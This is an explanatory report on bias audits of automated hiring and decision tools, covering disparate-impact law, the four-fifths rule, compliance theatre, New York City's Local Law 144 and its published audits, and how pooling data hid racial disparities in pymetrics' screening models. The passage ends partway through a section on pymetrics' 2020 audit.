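# Bias Audits of Deployed AI Systems: Formal Compliance and What Effective Monitoring and Oversight Require

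## What a bias audit measures and what makes one merely formal

A bias audit assesses whether a system treats or affects protected groups differently, using stated criteria. Protected groups are people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The systems discussed here rank job applicants, price loans or select benefit claimants for investigation. The vendor builds or sells the system, and the deployer, typically an employer, a bank or a public agency, uses it to make decisions about people.

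Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces algorithm auditing to older studies in which researchers sent closely matched pairs of testers, differing in ethnicity for instance, to the same landlords and compared how the landlords treated them.

Audits differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a commissioned audit, the vendor or deployer pays an outside firm to examine it. A fully independent audit is done by someone with no contract with the audited organisation, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts a paid outsider as independent only under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing, and otherwise treats the work as self-assessment. It also does not count journalists' investigations as audits, because journalists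 rarely have access to the system itself, though it acknowledges that other writers cite such investigations as model audits.

### Treatment and impact

Most of the vocabulary of bias audits comes from American employment law, which distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. In *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, the term covers tests designed or used to discriminate by race or sex. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, does not require intent. It occurs when a procedure that is neutral on its face gives a protected group a substantially lower rate of favourable outcomes.

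The Supreme Court recognised adverse impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer had required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and disproportionately excluded black applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out the current steps of a claim. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. A comparison of selection rates addresses only part of the first step, because it does not by itself identify the practice that caused the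 disparity.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The standard measure of adverse impact is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance to interview. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

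Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from the federal guidelines of 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule would flag it. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives a similar example, in which Hispanic applicants have a ratio of exactly 80% and the rule does not indicate adverse impact.

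Selecting 39 women instead of 40 does not make a selection process unfair, even if it crosses the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The EEOC explained that the agencies' rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. Under the regulation (EEOC, 2024), a gap smaller than the threshold can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

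Two examples show why those exceptions matter. If 2 of 4 men and 1 of 4 women advance, the ratio is 0.5, but advancing one more woman would close the gap. If 50,000 of 100,000 men and 41,000 of 100,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the rule, yet 9,000 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a screen, the impact ratio is 0.84, but the women's rejection rate is four times the men's.

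Disparate treatment is possible even when the ratio is 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two biases cancel out in the totals, but the model still applies different rules to individuals depending on their group.

The legal standing of disparate-impact rules is in dispute. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, reasoning that liability for effects alone pushes employers to base decisions on race. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment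 in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows regards the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. But the National Law Review also reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. An impact ratio remains a usable measurement whichever side prevails, because the dispute is about an employer's legal obligations when the ratio is low.

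### Where the idea of formal compliance comes from

An audit can comply fully with a rule and still be incapable of revealing discrimination. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the general pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. Where official procedure and daily work conflict, the organisation keeps both and loosens the connection between them. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and they noticed that organisations that do it are reluctant to inspect anything closely, since inspection would expose the gap.

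Lauren Edelman applied the idea to civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to statutes that forbade discrimination without defining compliance. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, a form of symbolic compliance that was easy to see and left managers much of their freedom. Edelman did not think such compliance was always empty, because an office created for show can acquire staff who press for real change. But she later argued that judges had come to accept the mere presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, and an audit report could easily be accepted in the same way.

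In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors who face an activity too complex to inspect directly tend to examine the organisation's own controls instead, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Power had earlier written of a "regress of mistrust", which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* applies to AI. If outsiders cannot tell whether an audit works, their distrust moves from the company to its auditor, who then needs auditing too.

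Compliance theatre is activity that satisfies or appears to satisfy a rule but could not reveal or change a discriminatory outcome. When that activity is an audit, writers on AI call it audit washing, as Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu did in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022).

### A model of proxy compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a formal model in which ordinary cost-cutting is enough to produce merely formal audits, even without cynicism.

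In the model, a vendor chooses two quantities. Auditability, *t*, is how open the system is to checking, for example through documentation and test results. Mitigation, *e*, is work that makes harm less likely. The probability of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without mitigation. A deployer buys the system only if *t* reaches a required floor, then decides how much monitoring, *m*, to do. Evidence of harm comes to light with probability 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help reveal it. The vendor expects to pay a penalty only if harm occurs and there is evidence of it.

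This vendor provides only the required minimum of auditability, because going further costs money, wins no extra sales and raises the chance of a penalty. Mitigation benefits the vendor only by reducing expected penalties, which are small if evidence seldom surfaces. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society. This gets worse when a deployer cannot easily switch vendors, because the deployer then gains little from discovering a problem and looks less hard for one.

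Their worked example sets θ at 0.6 and the floor at 0.2. Meeting the floor costs the vendor 0.02 in the model's units, while removing the harm entirely would cost 0.18. With a locked-in deployer and no independent auditor, the vendor leaves a 0.37 chance of harm. Making it easier for the deployer to switch vendors lowers that to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit right lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration rather than from data on real vendors, so the example describes a mechanism without showing how common it is.

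### Theatre, poor specification, or better than nothing

Critics and defenders of bias audits agree that many are weak. They disagree about why, and so about whether to repair them.

*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) takes the bleakest view, that the problem lies in how audits are set up. Fairness has many conflicting measures, and the choice among them typically falls to a firm whose client wants to pass. The chosen measure describes the algorithm but not the social conditions around it, such as the unequal schooling behind the credentials that a hiring model rewards. The company can then use the completed audit as a defence if anyone sues, and often has no obligation to fix what the auditor found.

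An auditor who reports error rates can pass a system that an auditor who reports selection rates would flag. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants can do the job, and a system picks exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, but the women's impact ratio is 0.67. Raising the ratio to 1 would mean turning away qualified men or advancing unqualified women.

Still, the argument in the ICLR Blogposts post proves less than the title suggests. A client can choose a flattering measure only where no rule fixes the measure in advance. The post also credits outside investigators, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for their 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, with showing that bias in such systems was systematic. Buolamwini and Gebru showed this by comparing results group by group. The post ends with a milder claim, that audits are incomplete rather than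 useless.

Others accept the arrangement but object that audits are too loosely specified. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, legislators have mostly left auditors to devise their own procedures, so quality varies and auditors risk liability for false assurance. The paper proposes that accredited auditors test systems against public criteria, each of which the evidence clearly does or does not satisfy, with the results published. The paper comes from practitioners who perform audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They know the practical gaps at first hand, but they also have a stake in the auditing business.

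Ferrara attributes the problem to the statistics. Comparing one number with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, as in the cases of 4 and 100,000 applicants above. Ferrara would replace the threshold with tests that adapt to a group's size and can indicate when there is too little data to tell. These changes are useful, but they do not give anyone a reason to act on the results. The vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model would still do only enough to meet the minimum requirement, even if it were better specified.

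Even a thin mandate can be useful, because without one employers may not collect the data an audit needs. If an employer never records which groups advance, neither it nor a regulator can compute an impact ratio. Under the federal guidelines, the EEOC and its fellow agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest. Federal pressure to keep these records is now weakening. Besides the planned rescission of the guidelines, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) describes the EEOC's July 2026 vote to propose ending the demographic reports that private employers with 100 or more staff have filed for decades. A city or state audit rule may soon be the main reason some employers measure adverse impact at all.

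The proxy compliance model gives this position some support, because a higher floor reduces harm even though the vendor still does the minimum. If the deployer does no monitoring, the worked example's formula gives a 0.42 chance of harm with the floor at 0.2 and 0.27 with the floor at 0.4.

The floor works in the model only because auditability helps to produce evidence. If α were zero, the required paperwork could never reveal anything, and a higher floor would cost the vendor money and change nothing else. The three positions differ mainly over the size of α. Those who say metric audits are theatre by their structure are in effect saying that α is close to zero for all of them. Those who blame poor specification think it is low but can rise. Defenders of the thin mandate need it to be above zero already, and they also need people not to mistake a thin result for proof of fairness, as Edelman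 thought judges did with equal-opportunity offices. General argument cannot settle the value of α, so it has to be found by looking at particular audits.

### Four questions for judging an audit

A bias audit is merely formal if the system could not have failed it, so an audit must specify in advance what result would count against the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses this requirement to distinguish audits from impact assessments, which end in an open list of risks. A system cannot fail an audit that reports a ratio without saying what level would indicate a problem, or one whose client chose the measure after seeing the numbers.

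*Does the audit measure the decisions actually made?* The ratio of 0.8 in the worked case describes who advanced for one job at one employer. The same software could produce a different ratio with a stricter cut-off score or different applicants. A vendor's test on sample data may therefore measure decisions that were never made about real applicants.

An auditor needs each applicant's outcome and group membership to calculate selection rates, and their qualifications to tell unfair treatment from the effect of a legitimate qualification. The vendor or deployer holds much of this data. Burnat and Davidson observe that the auditor and the company being audited can negotiate the audit's data, measures and publication rights, whereas an independent tester would impose them.

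*Does anything follow from a bad result?* Kun breaks accountability into three powers held by a forum, the body someone must answer to. The forum can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, however full the information. An auditor usually supplies only the information. If the employer in the example had an impact ratio of 0.5, honestly measured on real decisions and published in full, the women who applied would gain nothing from the audit unless somebody could make the employer change the system or stop using it.

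## New York City's mandatory annual audits and what they produced

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require annual bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) finished the detailed rule in April 2023 and began enforcing the law that July. The law requires fairly little of employers but makes them publish the audit results, so it is a practical test of whether a limited mandate is better than none.

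### Which tools count, and who decides

The law applies to automated employment decision tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which contains the statute and DCWP's rule, defines these as software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Screening at any stage counts, but only if the person has applied for a specific job. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that an employer doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés with software and decide whom to invite to apply.

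DCWP's rule narrows the definition to tools in which the computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much, so a formula whose weights a manager set falls outside the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this exempts the formula even if the manager chose the weights in order to discriminate. The rule also limits "substantially assist" to cases where employers rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

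Two employers can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. If one gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the other gives all three equal weight, it doesn't need one. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that it is unclear how anyone would find out if a hiring manager at the exempt company in fact paid most attention to the score.

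### What the auditor calculates

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women with white men. The law does not require figures for age, disability or other protected characteristics.

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor instead calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Scoring rates then replace selection rates in the impact ratio.

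This second calculation can miss a large disparity because employers set their own cut-off scores, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio in the audit is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 0.16 and 0.04, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

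The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. The records can be pooled from several employers, but an employer can rely on the audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from.

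Auditors may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. They leave out applicants of unknown race or sex altogether and report only their number.

### Publication without a pass mark

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website before using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. The employer does not have to send anything to DCWP, which keeps no public collection of audits. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

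A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so at $1,500 a day an employer could owe at most $547,500 in a year.

These penalties apply to missing audits and notices, not to bad results. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require them to act on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

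A Local Law 144 audit lacks the most basic feature of an audit described earlier, a result that would count as failure. In one of the rule's own examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups include only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women, so the ratio may mean little. But DCWP presented the table as a model of a completed audit and did not comment on the low ratios. The employer could post these results and keep using the tool.

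The law relies on publicity. The idea is that job seekers will read the audits and avoid biased employers, and that the risk of embarrassment or lawsuits will push employers towards fairer software. This can only work if employers publish their audits and people can find them.

### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

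The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the largest providers of internships, so the 5% is not an estimate for the whole city and is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. They also added employers they already knew had audits to the sampling list, which could make the figure too high.

The 95% of employers with no visible audit did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. An employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or kept the audit private. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers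 on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside the companies could check.

The published audits were very favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. The evidence for selective publication is mostly second-hand and cannot show how many audits are missing. But selective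 publication would fit employers' incentives, since a low ratio can help someone sue, usually only if it is published.

### What the published audits contain

In a larger search lasting about 18 months, Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. Only 31 organisations, including some vendors, had posted them. The collection covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Like Wright and colleagues, the team could not tell how many audits should have existed.

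In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is less inconsistent with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine out of 386 ratios below 0.8 than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. DCWP's rule includes an example of a résumé-screening audit in which just one of 23 ratios is below 0.8. In that example, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

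So the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. Some of the low ratios surely come from small groups, and more than half of the results with a low ratio showed no clear pattern in which group did worst. But in 41% of them, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. The audits revealed disparities worth investigating, though the law did not require anyone to investigate them.

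Other audits could not have revealed anything. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data consisted of invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every group gets about the same scoring rate, however the real tool treats people. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. An audit like this is compliance theatre in the strict sense. Its α in Burnat and Davidson's model from the previous section is zero, because it cannot produce evidence of harm.

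Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results that appear more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned HireVue tools. This may be lawful, since the rule allows employers to pool their data. But readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data went into its posted audit, so they could not learn how that employer's applicants had fared.

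Many reports lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the tool was first used, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, the job was not identified. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the researchers calculated that the missing data could hide many more ratios below 0.8.

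Comparing audits from one year to the next was also hard. Of 25 reports from 2023, the team found 2024 follow-ups for only 13. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous results unless someone had saved a copy.

Companies still made large claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

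### How auditors saw the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of them carried out the audits or helped companies prepare for them. The researchers had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined, so the interviews show what kinds of problems arose but not how common each one was.

Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. Their first difficulty was often a client asking whether an audit was worth the resources, and the next was getting the data. The law puts the duty on employers, but vendors often hold the records and were reluctant to hand over sensitive or proprietary material. One interviewee called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be aggressive with one to get the data.

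The law also leaves the choice of data largely to employers and auditors. The same interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". DCWP lets employers limit the data to a particular region or period and says only that the audit "should explain why". A reader of the summary could not check whether the explanation was the real reason.

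DCWP forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. Other clients collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased.

The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some advised clients on fixing the problems they found, while others thought this disqualified a person from being an auditor. In some early cases, another department of the employer's company did the audit, although the rule excludes anyone who works for the employer. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

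The interviews also contain some evidence that companies could learn from audits. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. They would have had no reason to react like this if every audit had been a formality.

### The employers' case and the supporters' case

Employers and vendors objected to the law before it took effect. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rule and found that vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad and too burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because they predicted that employers would use it to exempt themselves, but the test stayed in. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers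 had lobbied for a weaker definition. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral in the dispute, but the number of employers who later declared themselves exempt is consistent with the civil society groups' prediction.

Employers have good reasons to complain about how the law works. They must judge for themselves what counts as substantial assistance, and they are liable for audits that depend on a vendor's data. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 also gives potential plaintiffs useful evidence, and no federal rule protects an employer that discloses a disparity to comply with a local law. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit either. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise clients to risk the city's fines rather than publish.

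Part of that legal risk has since shrunk. Burrows recalls that the EEOC began applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology while Burrows was chair, whereas federal agencies now give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring claims, so employers still have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. The risk is a strong argument against making a company's website the only place an audit has to appear, but a much weaker one against measuring disparities, because an employer could report them to a regulator instead. Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both recommend a central repository of audits, but they would make it public, which would leave the legal risk in place.

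Supporters see the law as a beginning. One of the auditors in *Auditing Work* compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Consumer Reports, which worked with Wright and colleagues, calls the law a "starting gun". Wright and colleagues document the law's failures but still argue that it makes employers stop, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had chosen not to use such systems for jobs in New York City. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also said the law had given clients a reason to look at how they managed AI more generally.

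These benefits are plausible, but the evidence is mainly what a few companies and auditors have said about themselves. Nobody has shown that hiring in New York became less discriminatory. An employer that stops using its software may not treat applicants more fairly, because the people who replace it may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their decisions. The clearest benefit so far is to research. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues would not have had 116 audits to examine or found the defects in them.

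### Enforcement and changes in 2026

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks complainants to name the tool and describe any notice they received. But an applicant whose employer ignored the law usually received no notice and may not know that a tool was used. People who believe that a tool discriminated against them have to go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

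The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the December 2025 findings, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line. The city misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached DCWP.

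DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are possible breaches of the law's requirements, not findings of discrimination. But they suggest that null compliance is only part of the trouble, because these audits were public and DCWP still missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found.

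DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most because they would let the agency check how an employer uses a tool instead of relying on the employer's view that it is exempt.

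The agency has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

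It is unclear whether DCWP's aggressive new enforcement posture has reached Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. The worker-protection cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern other matters. DCWP won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency over illegal placement fees, and food delivery platforms agreed to pay more than $5 million over alleged violations of minimum pay rules. Both sums far exceed the maximum penalty for a year of violating the audit requirement.

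The audit requirement appears unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page for employers and applicants, still directed readers to the 2021 law, the rule and the same answers to common questions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change the rules for private employers.

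In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. According to Hoodline (2026), the office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement in cases involving hiring, housing, credit and city services. That could fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would still have to know or suspect that software had screened them before they could complain.

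## How pooling jobs and stages hides discrimination

Suppose an employer uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs, and 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
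| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Pooling means combining data from several jobs, employers or stages before computing a rate. An auditor who pools these two jobs reports an impact ratio of 1, a perfect result, even though the ratio in each job is below 0.8, against white applicants in job A and against Black applicants in job B. The success of other Black applicants in job A does not help those who were screened out of job B.

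Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose job A passes 80% of each group and job B passes 40% of each. If 800 white and 200 Black people apply for job A, and 200 white and 800 Black people apply for job B, then 720 white applicants pass but only 480 Black applicants do. The pooled ratio is 0.67, although the software passes both groups at the same rate in each job. Because the pooled ratio also depends on which jobs people applied for, an auditor can't rely on it to judge the software, whether the ratio is high or low.

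### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on how much pooling hides in practice comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games instead of résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics screened all the applications and supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

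Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The average position received 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at anyone the model did not recommend.

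When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, pymetrics' models passed. They recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from aggregate results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

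| Group | Pooled rate of recommendation | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

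The last column uses the corrected count of positions. It is easy to misread because it gives a share of applications, not of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to such positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

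Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured racial group in each position, another 11,513 of those applications (about 29%) would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications (about 25%).

Stanford HAI explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with a case like jobs A and B, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. Reversals as sharp as the one in job A seem to have been rare at pymetrics, since only 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants even before the correction. Dilution probably mattered more, since positions with wide gaps were pooled with a much larger number that had narrow ones. Black applicants may also have applied more often to positions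 for which the tool recommended most people, which would have raised their pooled rate.

Grouping the positions by occupation still hid adverse impact. In management jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, which looks acceptable, but 9 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact before correction. Only architecture and engineering had an average below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants. An auditor who reported one ratio per occupation would have missed almost all the adverse impact that the separate tests detected.

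### The earlier audit that pymetrics passed

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to prevent them. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it would "proactively debias" each of its algorithms. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the procedure. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players of its games, with equal proportions from each racial and gender group. If any group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest, a data scientist looked for a different combination of game features. If no model was both accurate enough and fair enough, pymetrics did not deploy one.

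Wilson and colleagues audited this procedure in the summer of 2020, and pymetrics paid their university for the work. They examined the code from seven completed projects and had the full data for one of them. They checked that the code computed the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They also posed as a dishonest client and fed the system manipulated data about current employees, but no biased model got through. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit and that its models conformed to the four-fifths rule.

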